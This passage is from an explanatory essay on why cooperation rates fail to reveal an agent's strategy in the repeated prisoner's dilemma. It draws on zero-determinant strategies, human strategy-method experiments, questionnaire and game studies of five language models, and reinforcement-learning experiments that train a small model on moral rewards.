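The left side is how often the agent switches from cooperating to defecting, and the right side is how often it switches back. The two must match because an agent cannot stop cooperating twice without starting again in between. *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (2020) works out what this requires of deterministic strategies. The entry for reverse tit-for-tat below follows from the same equation.

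| Strategy | What the identity requires in the long run |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CD and DC are equally frequent |
| Reverse tit-for-tat | CC and DD are equally frequent |
| Win-stay lose-shift | CD and DD are equally frequent |
| Grim trigger, memory-one form | CD has a frequency of zero |
| Repeat | Nothing |

For tit-for-tat, equal frequencies of CD and DC mean that both players earn the same on average, whoever the partner is.

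The identity grew out of a formula for the players' long-run payoffs that the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson derived in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). One column of numbers in the formula, (p1 − 1, p2 − 1, p3, p4), depends on one player alone. Akin calls this column the Press-Dyson vector. According to the identity, if each of its entries is multiplied by the frequency of its state, the four products add up to zero. A player who chooses the vector to match a combination of the two players' payoffs can therefore force a fixed relation between their scores. Press and Dyson call such policies zero-determinant strategies.

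One of their examples is the policy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it ensures that the agent's average payoff exceeds 1 point by three times as much as its partner's does. Against a partner that always cooperates, only CC and DC occur, and the identity becomes f(CC) × 2/13 = f(DC) × 7/26. CC therefore makes up 7/11 of the rounds, so the agent cooperates 64 per cent of the time. It earns 3.73 points a round while its partner earns 1.91. An evaluator who saw only the cooperation rate could mistake this extortionate agent for a fairly cooperative one.

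The identity does not help the evaluator recover the policy, because it is one equation with four unknowns. Once the evaluator knows the long-run state frequencies, the cooperation rate adds no information, since it equals f(CC) + f(CD). *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* proves that, against a partner with a reactive strategy, any agent can switch to a policy that depends only on its own past moves without changing either player's payoff. If the partner looks back one round, the substitute policy cooperates after its own cooperation with a probability equal to the average of p1 and p2, weighted by how often CC and CD occurred. After its own defection, it uses the corresponding average of p3 and p4. An agent that responds strongly to its partner can therefore get the same results as one that ignores its partner's moves.

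### Opposite agents with the same rate and the same payoff

Suppose the retaliator and the reverse retaliator each play a long game against a partner that uses the retaliator's policy, noisy tit-for-tat. The partner cooperates with probability 0.9 after the agent cooperates and 0.1 after the agent defects.

After CC, the retaliator and the partner each cooperate with probability 0.9, so the next state is CC with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After CD, the retaliator cooperates with probability 0.1, because its partner has just defected, while the partner cooperates with probability 0.9. The next state is then DC with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The full matrix for the retaliator is:

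| From | To CC | To CD | To DC | To DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| CD | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| DC | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| DD | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

For the reverse retaliator it is:

| From | To CC | To CD | To DC | To DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| CD | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| DC | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
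| DD | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

In both matrices, every row and every column adds up to 1, so if the four states each have a probability of 0.25 in one round, they also do in the next. No entry is zero, so these are the only long-run frequencies. Both agents cooperate in half of all rounds and earn an average of (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round. In both games, the partner also cooperates half the time and earns the same average.

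The evaluator cannot separate the agents by cooperation rate, payoff, the partner's behaviour or how often each pair of moves occurred, even though their policies differ as much as when the partner ignored them and opposite responses cancelled at fixed frequencies. A coin-flipper would again get the same results. It is the substitute that *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* describes, because 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5 whichever move the agent made last.

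The two agents differ in the order of their moves. The retaliator usually stays in CC or DD, or alternates between CD and DC, and its spells of mutual cooperation last 5.3 rounds on average. The reverse retaliator tends to cycle from CC to DC to DD to CD and back to CC, and its spells of mutual cooperation last 1.1 rounds on average. An analyst who pairs each of the agent's moves with the partner's previous move will find that the retaliator cooperates after 10 per cent of the partner's defections and the reverse retaliator after 90 per cent. The analyst could also tell them apart from the agent's moves alone, since the retaliator makes the same move as two rounds earlier 82 per cent of the time and the reverse retaliator only 18 per cent.

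The retaliator and the reverse retaliator have the same cooperation rate in the long run, but their rates can differ in short games. If both players open by cooperating, the retaliator's expected cooperation rate over ten rounds is 0.72 and the reverse retaliator's is 0.51. Over 100 rounds, the rates are 0.53 and 0.50. If both players instead open by cooperating or defecting with equal probability, the expected rates are the same from the first round.

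The tie also depends on the partner punishing as reliably as it rewards. Suppose the partner is more forgiving and cooperates with probability 0.3 after a defection. The retaliator then cooperates 65 per cent of the time and the reverse retaliator 45 per cent. The partner follows the same rule in both games, but cooperates in 69 per cent of rounds with the retaliator and 57 per cent with the reverse retaliator. So part of the gap between the agents comes from the states each has brought about.

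### A reversal from unequal exposure

Unequal exposure can produce a Simpson reversal, in which the agent that cooperates more in each state has the lower pooled rate. Suppose agent A cooperates with probability 0.9 after its partner cooperates and 0.3 after its partner defects, while agent B's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If A makes 20 per cent of its decisions after its partner cooperates and B makes 80 per cent, A's pooled rate is 0.42 and B's is 0.68.

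The more cooperative policy can produce the lower cooperation rate even when both agents face the same partner program. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger by the whole-history rule, so it cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects for good. In a ten-round game, A opens with a defection and B with cooperation, and each then follows its usual probabilities. Only one of A's nine remaining decisions follows a cooperative move by the partner, compared with an average of 57 per cent of B's. A has the more cooperative policy, but because it defected in the first round, it cooperates in only 37 per cent of these nine decisions, while B cooperates in 54 per cent.

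With other partners, exposure exaggerates the difference instead. Against the noisy tit-for-tat partner, A has a long-run rate of 0.69 and B has 0.50, a gap of 0.19, although A's probability of cooperating is only 0.10 higher in each state. The gap widens because A's extra cooperation leads the partner to cooperate more, which raises A's own rate further. Standardised rates, which apply the same state frequencies to both agents, would reduce the gap to 0.10.

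### States that never occur

Standardising works only if each agent has made some decisions in every state. Akin calls a policy agreeable if it always cooperates after mutual cooperation. If two agents with agreeable policies both open by cooperating and neither makes a mistake, they stay in CC for the whole game. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver are all agreeable, so any two of them produce the same log. That log shows that P(C|CC) is 1 but gives no estimate of the other three probabilities. Eight of the sixteen deterministic memory-one policies fit it perfectly, however many rounds it contains. Pal and colleagues found that five language models with different conditional probabilities produced such logs, cooperating in every observed round.

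A log of unbroken mutual defection has the same limitation. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always-defect all defect after DD, so if both players open by defecting, the log does not show whether either would respond to cooperation by cooperating.

In the experiments in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, participants built models of strategies to fit game histories. When several strategies fitted equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes defection. An evaluator with the same habit might conclude that a language model plays tit-for-tat when it would have cooperated whatever its partner did. These two strategies are easy to confuse in practice because language models mostly adopt cooperative strategies like them, according to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026).

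A single defection by the partner separates tit-for-tat from always cooperate, but not from grim trigger, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect in reply. Those two differ only if the partner returns to cooperation while the agent is still punishing it, after which tit-for-tat cooperates again and grim trigger keeps defecting. The distinction also matters for human players. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) asked participants directly for their strategies, and always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger made up the majority of the answers.

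Experimenters can reach more states by adding noise, which flips some moves at random. To test how much this helps, Nay and Gilligan (2016), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models*, simulated about 17 million rounds between tit-for-tat and grim trigger players, in games of 4,000 rounds, and used an algorithm to infer one player's strategy from the moves. Six entries in each strategy could be identified from play. Without noise, most of the estimated strategies had at least two entries wrong. When both players' moves were flipped with a probability between 0.025 and 0.325, every estimate was correct. Above that range, errors rose quickly because the player's moves were becoming random. When only the partner's moves were noisy, the estimates were correct at every level above 0.025, so adding noise only to the partner's moves is safer. These results come from two simple strategies and very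 long games. A language model's strategy would be much harder to identify from ten rounds.

Noise can also change the behaviour it is meant to expose. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with a known chance of 1/8 or 1/16 that the computer would reverse a player's intended move. They note that noise makes strategies easier to distinguish because more histories occur. But it also made participants more lenient. In the noisy games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, participants cooperated in 63 to 77 per cent of rounds immediately after their partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in comparable games without noise. A player who knows that a defection may be an accident has a reason to overlook it, so the response measured under noise may not hold in a game without noise.

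If the experimenter flips the agent's moves too, its responses will look weaker in the log than they are, unless the log records the moves the agent intended. Flipping each move with probability ε multiplies the measured response to provocation by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 1/8, a tit-for-tat player has a measured response of −0.75 instead of −1.

Forced defections, in which a scripted partner defects in a chosen round, give the experimenter more control. Suppose instead that a partner always cooperates, except that each of its moves is flipped with probability 0.05. In 63 per cent of ten-round games, it never defects in the first nine rounds, and a defection in the tenth comes too late for a reply. A partner programmed to defect in round four provokes the agent in every game. The experimenter can also program it to cooperate afterwards, to test whether the agent forgives.

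Forced defections by the partner still leave some states unvisited. An agent that always cooperates after CC and CD, and opens by cooperating, never reaches DC or DD, whatever its partner does. To learn what it would do in those states, the experimenter has to flip one of the agent's own moves or ask it directly.

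## Experiments that ask for a choice in every state

Experimenters can collect moves for states a player never reached by describing each state to the player and asking for a move. For a player that looks back one round, this takes five questions, one about the opening move and one each about CC, CD, DC and DD. The experimenter decides how often to ask each question, so every state can have the same number of answers and the player's own moves no longer affect how often each state appears. The design's weakness is that the player answers about rounds it has not played.

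### The strategy method in human experiments

Economists call this design the strategy method and trace it to a 1967 paper by the game theorist Reinhard Selten. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr used a variant of it in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001) to learn whether people give more when others do. They had 44 undergraduates play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid each of the four players 0.4 tokens, so it earned the group 1.6 tokens but left the contributor 0.6 worse off.

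The students first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would give. They then filled in a table with the contribution they would make for each of the 21 possible average contributions by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. Afterwards a die selected one player in each group, whose contribution was taken from the table based on the other three players' first contributions. Any entry in the table could therefore affect the payments. The students played only once, so nobody could use a contribution to build a reputation.

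Twenty-two students (50 per cent) entered higher contributions when the others contributed more. Fischbacher and colleagues call them conditional cooperators. Thirteen students (about 30 per cent) entered zero in every row. Six (14 per cent) roughly matched the others up to an average of 10 tokens, then gave steadily less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

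As others' contributions rose above 10 tokens, the conditional cooperators gave more and the six students with hump-shaped tables gave less. But the two groups' ordinary contributions were almost the same, averaging 8.4 tokens for the conditional cooperators and 9.0 for the other six. These averages are rough because one group had only six students and individual contributions varied a lot. Still, an experimenter who had collected only the ordinary contributions would have had no reason to separate the two groups.

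Later experimenters extended the method. Cheung, for example, used a more complete version to study how people's willingness to cooperate with others or punish them depends on how cooperative the others are.

### Five questions for five language models

Pal and colleagues put the same kind of question to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. All five now have successors, so the study is more useful for its method than as a description of current models.

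The prompt described an interaction with another agent over "several rounds", with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It avoided the usual vocabulary of the prisoner's dilemma and called the moves L (cooperation) and R. It then gave both players' moves and points from the previous round and asked for a single letter, without an explanation. It defined the final reward as the total number of points but did not tell the model to maximise anything. Pal and colleagues asked each model each of the five questions 50 times. The table shows how many of the 50 answers were cooperative and the cooperation rate over the four states, excluding the opening move.

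| Model | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Rate over four states | Closest named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.75 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | 0.36 | Win-stay lose-shift (roughly) |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Grim trigger, memory-one form |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | 0.64 | Between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift |
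| Llama 3.3 | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | 0.70 | Generous tit-for-tat (roughly) |

Every model always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and only Llama ever cooperated after the partner had exploited it. The models differed most in DC, where the agent has just exploited a cooperative partner. Claude and Llama almost always returned to cooperation, Gemini and GPT-4o almost never did, and GPT-5 did so about half the time.

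Despite these differences, all five strategies are what theorists call partners when the game never ends. A partner strategy cooperates fully with a copy of itself, and no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against that copy. If the game has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama still qualify.

Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the answers fairly consistent, including a temperature of zero for four of the models. Temperature controls the randomness in the choice of each word. At zero, a model picks the most likely answer, so Llama's 28 cooperative answers after DD probably mean that the two letters were almost tied. A count of 50 may come from only a slight preference, and the same model might sometimes defect at a higher temperature.

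### Opposite responses to a defection

After cooperating, each model cooperated much less if its partner had defected than if its partner had cooperated. The response to provocation was −0.74 for Llama and −1 for the other four models. After defecting, the models differed in the direction of their response to the partner's defection.

| Model | Cooperation after DC | Cooperation after DD | Response to provocation |
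|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.42 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 1.00 | +0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.98 | 0.56 | −0.42 |

After defecting, Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated more if the partner had also defected, and Llama cooperated less. Win-stay lose-shift has a response of +1 here, and tit-for-tat has −1. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the three nonzero responses, since Pal and colleagues' confidence intervals for DC and DD do not overlap for any of these models.

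GPT-5 and Llama also have the same cooperation rate over these two states. GPT-5 cooperated 27 + 50 = 77 times in 100, and Llama cooperated 49 + 28 = 77 times. Their opposite responses cancel out, as those of the retaliator and the reverse retaliator do, but here the answers come from real models.

A further experiment suggests that the contrast between GPT-5 and Llama extends beyond one set of payoffs. Pal and colleagues gave 10 points for mutual cooperation, 0 to an exploited cooperator, 10 + *x* to a player who exploits a cooperator, and *x* for mutual defection. With a larger *x*, a player gives up more points by cooperating, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma for every *x* from 1 to 9. GPT-5 cooperated more after DD than after DC in all nine of these games. Llama did the opposite in seven of them, including every game with *x* of 4 or more. Some of Llama's gaps were small (43 answers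 against 50 when *x* was 5), so the repeated pattern is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

The same experiment tested whether the models respond sensibly to incentives. GPT-5 did so fairly smoothly, and its cooperation after exploiting the partner fell from 32 of 50 answers at *x* = 1 to 11 at *x* = 9. Claude gave the same answers in all nine games. Llama's cooperation after the partner exploited it was erratic. It went from 43 to 13, 30, 17 and 5 as *x* rose from 1 to 5, and then back up to 17.

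### Ten-round games

Pal and colleagues also had the models play 15 ten-round games, in which each model faced every other model once and itself once. The prompt listed every earlier move and told the models that the interaction would last "at least 10 rounds", so they did not know which round was the last.

All five models cooperated in every round of every game, so each had a cooperation rate of 1, although their rates over the four states in the questionnaire ranged from 0.25 to 0.75. The games confirmed the answers about CC, but no game reached another state. Gemini had defected in 9 of its 50 opening answers but opened every game with cooperation. That is not surprising, because with a 0.82 probability of cooperating each time, all six of its openings (it filled both seats in one game) would be cooperative about 30 per cent of the time.

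In a second set of 15 games, the prompt fixed the length at ten rounds. Four models again cooperated throughout. GPT-5 cooperated for the first nine rounds of each game it played and defected in the tenth.

GPT-5 cooperated in rounds 1 to 9 of each game and defected in round 10, so its pooled cooperation rate was 0.9. An agent that defected at random one time in ten would be expected to have the same rate, but it could exploit its partner in any round. Dividing the log by state does not separate the two patterns, because everyone cooperated until the last round and all of GPT-5's decisions after the first round therefore followed CC. It cooperated in eight of these nine decisions in each game, so an analyst who did not also sort the moves by round would estimate P(C|CC) as 0.89 and might conclude that GPT-5 cooperates unreliably.

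GPT-5's play fits the argument for defecting in a known last round, but not the extension of that argument to earlier rounds. The other models did not defect even in the last round. A single interaction with nothing to follow has the same incentives as a known last round, but when the prompt described one, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in all 50 answers, Gemini in 42 and Llama in none. Claude and GPT-4o may have cooperated in the last round because of the nine rounds of cooperation before it, or because they did not connect the round number with the length of the game.

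Pal and colleagues also calculated how the strategies from the questionnaire would score in 15 tournaments with different payoffs and prompts. Each strategy played all five, including a copy of itself, and Claude's had the highest total in 12 of the tournaments. In the tournament based on the original five questions, the totals ranged only from 14.55 to 14.98 out of a possible 15, so the scores also hid most of the differences between the strategies. Gemini came last there largely because its strategy occasionally opens with a defection, after which GPT-4o's grim trigger defects in every later round. These calculations assume that the models would follow their questionnaire answers in play.

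### Answers when the model sees two rounds

To test whether the models' choices depend on more than the last round, Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds and asked for a choice 50 times for each of the sixteen possible histories. The table shows the results for Claude and GPT-5.

| Model | Two rounds ago | Last round CC | Last round CD | Last round DC | Last round DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
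| Claude Sonnet 4 | CC | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | CD | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | DC | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | DD | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | CC | 50 | 0 | 32 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | CD | 50 | 0 | 25 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | DC | 46 | 46 | 1 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | DD | 50 | 2 | 8 | 31 |

Claude punished a partner that had exploited it two rounds earlier. It defected even if both had cooperated in the round since, and cooperated only if it had exploited the partner in that round. After the other three outcomes two rounds earlier, it played win-stay lose-shift.

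Claude's response to provocation after its own defection depended on how many rounds it saw. When Claude saw one round, it cooperated after both DC and DD, so the response was zero. When it saw two rounds, the response was −1 if the partner had exploited it two rounds back and +1 otherwise.

The one-round question about DC doesn't include the reason for the earlier defection, which could have been punishment or unprovoked exploitation. With two rounds of history, Claude returned to cooperation after punishing the other player but kept defecting after exploiting them unprovoked. Its 50 cooperative answers to the one-round question match its behavior after punishing.

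GPT-5 made a similar distinction about its partner's defections. When it saw one round, it never cooperated after CD. When it saw two rounds, it cooperated after CD in 46 of 50 answers if it had exploited the partner in the earlier round, and in 2 of 150 otherwise. It seems to have accepted a defection that could count as retaliation.

The two-round answers also allow a limited test of the response to inequality. Mutual defection (DD) leaves the gap in points unchanged, so an analyst can compare histories that end in DD with the agent ahead to those that end in DD with it behind. Claude cooperated in all 50 answers when it was ahead and in none when it was behind, a response of +1. GPT-5 cooperated in 42 of 50 answers when it was ahead and 16 of 50 when it was behind, a response of +0.52. The other three models had a response of zero, because Llama always cooperated in these histories and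 Gemini and GPT-4o never did.

These figures do not prove that Claude and GPT-5 compare scores, because delayed punishment would produce the same answers. When the history has only two rounds and the last is DD, the agent is behind exactly when its partner exploited it in the first. A longer history could separate the two explanations. An agent could exploit its partner, cooperate with it for several rounds, and then be exploited. The scores would be level, but the partner's defection would be hard to read as immediate retaliation. The prompt also needs checking, because the template printed in the supplement gives both players the same points for the latest round. This may only be a misprint, but if the models saw it, they read false scores after every CD and DC.

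Adding a second round of history lowered Claude's overall cooperation rate from 0.75 to 0.44 and raised Llama's from 0.70 to 0.87, with every history weighted equally. Llama now always defected if the partner had exploited it in both rounds, but mostly or always cooperated if the partner had exploited it only in the latest one. *The Memory Curse* (2026), which varies how many past rounds a model can see, attributes a loss of cooperative intent to longer recall. Claude's answers fit that account, but Llama cooperated more with the longer history.

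### Sensitivity to wording

A questionnaire is more useful if irrelevant changes to the question don't change the answers. In two of their experiments, Pal and colleagues changed the prompt. One experiment replaced "the previous round" and "a new round" with "the first round" and "the second round". The other added that the interaction would end with a given probability after each round. The table shows the number of cooperative answers out of 50.

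| Prompt | GPT-5 after DC | GPT-5 after DD | Llama after DC | Llama after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 50 | 49 | 28 |
| Earlier round called the first | 29 | 46 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 per cent chance of ending | 43 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 per cent chance of ending | 9 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 cooperated more after DD than after DC in every version, but Llama's negative response appeared only with the original wording. Gemini's positive response nearly disappeared when the prompt named the rounds, with 1 cooperative answer after DC and 4 after DD. The contrast between Gemini and Llama therefore depends on how the prompt describes the earlier round. Naming the rounds also rules out any earlier history, but that information would not affect a memory-one strategy.

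Adding the sentence about the game ending changed Llama's strategy from a rough generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger, and its cooperation rate over the four states fell from 0.70 to 0.25. A 1 per cent chance of ending means a game of 100 rounds on average, which gives a player more reason to restore cooperation than "several rounds" does. Raising the chance to 50 per cent made no further difference, so Llama seems to have responded to the presence of the sentence rather than the number in it. GPT-5 cooperated less as the game became shorter, as theory predicts, and Claude did not respond to the change. The supplement's two tables for this experiment give conflicting results for Gemini and GPT-4o, so the findings for those two models are less certain.

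Sentences about the model's goal had larger effects. When the prompt added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude defected in every state, including after mutual cooperation. With "Be a saint", four models always cooperated. Llama's cooperation rate over the four states rose only from 0.70 to 0.75, and this small rise hides that Llama became less forgiving, since its cooperation after the partner exploited it fell from 13 answers in 50 to none.

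Changes that leave the game mathematically the same can alter a model's choices. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) finds that the scale of the payoffs affects both cooperation rates and the strategies analysts infer, and that the size of the effect depends on the model and the prompt's language. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes that researchers test for such effects before drawing conclusions. Its case study varies the persona, the instructions and the format of the history while keeping a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed.

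The labels and order of the moves may also matter. In every prompt that Pal and colleagues print, L is the cooperative move and comes first. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six newer models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by not matching. He rotated the letters and the order of the options across 12 versions of each prompt. In a version of the game whose payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action, Gemma 4, with step-by-step reasoning, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as the matching player. Each action came first in half the prompts, so pooling the replies gave each action a share of one half and hid this pattern.

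Foster found that the order mattered mainly when the payoffs left the model indifferent, for models that reason before answering. A preference for L cannot explain the many states in which the five models always chose R. But it could affect choices in states where a model is close to indifferent. These may include the states with intermediate counts, such as Gemini's 21, GPT-5's 27 and Llama's 28, and the opposite responses depend on those counts. Repeating the questions with the labels and their order swapped would show how much of the contrast remains.

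### Hypothetical answers and actual play

There is some evidence that people's hypothetical answers are reliable. After their experiment, Fischbacher and colleagues asked the students to fill in the contribution table again with no money at stake, and the results were almost identical. The students' ordinary contributions also mostly agreed with their tables. Those who had entered zero throughout gave 2.0 tokens on average, far less than the conditional cooperators. Even these contributions could be consistent with their tables, because a selfish player might contribute in the hope that the fourth member would give more in return, as set by that member's table.

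This evidence does not carry over easily to language models. The students had just made decisions for money, while the models received no payment in either the questionnaire or the games. Foster considers it an open question whether a model treats such a task as hypothetical or real. He also cites a study by Silva (2025) in which models could state the equilibrium strategy for matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors but failed to play it.

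Asking a model for its move in each state comes closer to actual play than asking it to name a strategy. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies to language models the economists' distinction between stated preferences (the principles someone professes) and revealed preferences (those shown in concrete choices). Pal and colleagues asked for a move in a concrete situation, so their data are closer to revealed preferences. But the prompt supplied the history, which may include moves the model never made. GPT-4o, for example, was asked what it would do after exploiting a partner, although it cooperated in every round of its own games.

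Every model cooperated after CC in all its questionnaire answers and in every round of the games with an open length. The answers for CD, DC and DD, where the models differ, can't be checked against the games. GPT-5's defections in the tenth round show that a model's answer about CC can fail to predict its play when the question leaves out information the model would have in the game, such as how many rounds remain.

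Claude's two sets of answers cannot both describe its play. Against a partner that always defects, the one-round answers imply that Claude would alternate between cooperation and defection, giving a cooperation rate of one half. The two-round answers imply that it would repeatedly cooperate once and then defect twice, giving a rate of one third. The predictions first differ in the third round, so a short game against such a partner would show which set of answers, if either, matches what Claude does.

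## Experiments that train models on different objectives

An evaluator who questions a finished model sees its choices but not the objective behind them. Training a model with reinforcement learning lets an experimenter set the objective, because the training makes higher-reward choices more likely. The experimenter can then check whether the model's cooperation rate, or its response to a defection, is enough to tell which reward it was trained on.

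### Four rewards for the same game

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) ran this kind of experiment on Gemma2-2b-it, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so exploiting a cooperator earned one point less than in the usual version. The prompt showed the payoff table and both players' last moves, labeled the moves "action1" and "action2", and never mentioned cooperation. In it, they asked the model which action would get the highest possible score, even when the reward depended on something other than the model's own points.

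Training lasted 1,000 episodes. Each episode started from a random pair of last moves, and the model then played five rounds against tit-for-tat or three rounds against another model that was learning at the same time. After each episode, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusted the model. Tennant and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

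The researchers compared four main rewards. One is based on deontological ethics, which judges an action by whether it follows a rule, and another on utilitarian ethics, which judges an action by the total welfare it produces.

| Reward | What the model received for each move |
|---|---|
| Game | Its own points |
| Deontological | −3 if it defected after the partner had cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | Its own points plus the partner's points |
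| Combined | Its own points, minus 3 if it defected after the partner had cooperated |

Under all four rewards, the model received −6 if it answered with anything other than one of the two actions.

The next table shows how much more reward a model gets in one round by cooperating than by defecting. With these payoffs, the difference does not depend on what the partner does in that round.

| Reward | Partner last cooperated | Partner last defected | Best policy for a single round |
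|---|---|---|---|
| Game | −1 | −1 | Always defect |
| Deontological | +3 | 0 | Cooperate after cooperation, either move after defection |
| Utilitarian | +2 | +2 | Always cooperate |
| Combined | +2 | −1 | Tit-for-tat |

For example, a model with the combined reward gains 1 point by defecting. If its partner has just cooperated, defecting also loses it 3 points, so it scores 2 points higher by cooperating.

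The models trained on the game reward learned to defect against tit-for-tat. In a long game with these payoffs, even a selfish player does better by cooperating with tit-for-tat, unless it values the next round's points at less than a third of the current round's. The models therefore probably learned from the immediate payoff of each move, and a model that looks further ahead may choose differently. A patient player would gain by switching to cooperation, although Tennant and colleagues call the defection a classic Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

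Always cooperating with a tit-for-tat opponent fits a utilitarian player, but it also fits a selfish player that gives enough weight to later rounds. An evaluator who wants to infer a model's reward from its behaviour therefore also needs to know how heavily the model weights future rewards.

### Behaviour after a defection

The deontological and utilitarian models both learned to cooperate when trained against tit-for-tat. The utilitarian models reached mutual cooperation. The deontological models almost never defected against a cooperator, and they developed a general tendency to cooperate, although their reward did not require it.

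The difference appeared when Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models against a partner that moved at random. Each model played ten episodes of five rounds, with new labels for the two actions. The utilitarian models cooperated almost every time, whatever the partner had just done. The deontological models almost always cooperated after the partner cooperated but mostly defected after it defected.

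The two kinds of model behave differently only after a defection, so the difference does not appear with a cooperative partner. The table gives the rates for idealised versions of the models, assuming that the deontological one defects after every defection.

| Model | Partner always cooperates | Partner defects half the time | Response to provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Deontological | 100% | 50% | −1 |
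| Utilitarian | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Combined | 100% | 50% | −1 |

The response to provocation alone does not identify the reward either. It is zero for both the game model and the utilitarian model, so an evaluator also needs the cooperation rate to tell them apart.

The idealised deontological and combined models both play tit-for-tat, so even the full set of conditional probabilities would not distinguish them, but changing the payoffs could. If every payoff were ten times larger, defecting would gain 10 points, and a model that maximised its points minus a penalty of 3 would always defect. A model that only avoided the penalty would still cooperate after its opponent cooperated. This test would work only if the models had learned their rewards as general formulas, which is uncertain.

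The deontological models' reward also doesn't easily explain why they tended to retaliate. After an opponent defected, they received zero for either move, so always cooperating would have earned them as much as tit-for-tat. The retaliation may have come from the prompt, which asked for the highest score, or from habits the model had before this training.

The training partner helps to explain why the same models preferred cooperation in training but mostly defected after a defection in the test. A model that cooperates with tit-for-tat gets cooperation back, so it meets fewer defections. Suppose a model cooperates after every cooperation and after 30 per cent of defections. If each pair of previous moves is equally likely at the start, it would cooperate in about 73 per cent of its five moves against tit-for-tat and 65 per cent against a random partner. The new action labels in the test may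 also have contributed to the change.

Other kinds of training can also produce tit-for-tat. In an example game from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained with an algorithm called AdAlign defected after its partner defected, then resumed cooperating once its partner did. Forgiver would have made the same moves, because it differs from tit-for-tat only after mutual defection.

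### Scoring one model by another model's objective

Tennant and colleagues also scored each model on moral regret, which they define as the highest moral reward available minus the reward the model received. When regret was measured with the deontological reward, the utilitarian models did as well as the models trained on that reward.

This happened because a model that always cooperates never defects against a cooperator. The deontological score counts only that mistake, so it cannot distinguish a model that follows the rule from one that always cooperates.

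A utilitarian score has a different weakness. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the two players together earn 2 points per round, plus 2 for each player who cooperates. So if the partner ignores the agent's moves, the agent's utilitarian score depends only on its pooled cooperation rate. The next table applies both measures to 50 moves with a partner that defects half the time.

| Policy | Cooperation rate | Total deontological penalty | Average joint points per round |
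|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 0 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 0 | 4 |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 37.5 | 4 |
| Reverse tit-for-tat | 50% | 75 | 4 |
| Always defect | 0% | 75 | 3 |

Tit-for-tat and reverse tit-for-tat have the same utilitarian score, although tit-for-tat never defects against a cooperator and reverse tit-for-tat always does. Reverse tit-for-tat and always defect have the same deontological penalty, although reverse tit-for-tat cooperates after every defection. Together, the two scores distinguish all five policies in this example, but they would not distinguish every possible policy.

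In the appendix to their experiment, Tennant and colleagues measured reciprocity, or how often a model's move matched its partner's previous one. Models trained on the game reward answered defection with defection more often than chance. A model that always defects would do the same, so this result alone doesn't show retaliation. The models also defected against cooperators more often than chance, which fits general defection better than retaliation.

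### Averages over training runs

Models trained on the combined reward learned to avoid defecting against cooperators. Averaged over the five runs, they cooperated and defected about equally often during training against tit-for-tat.

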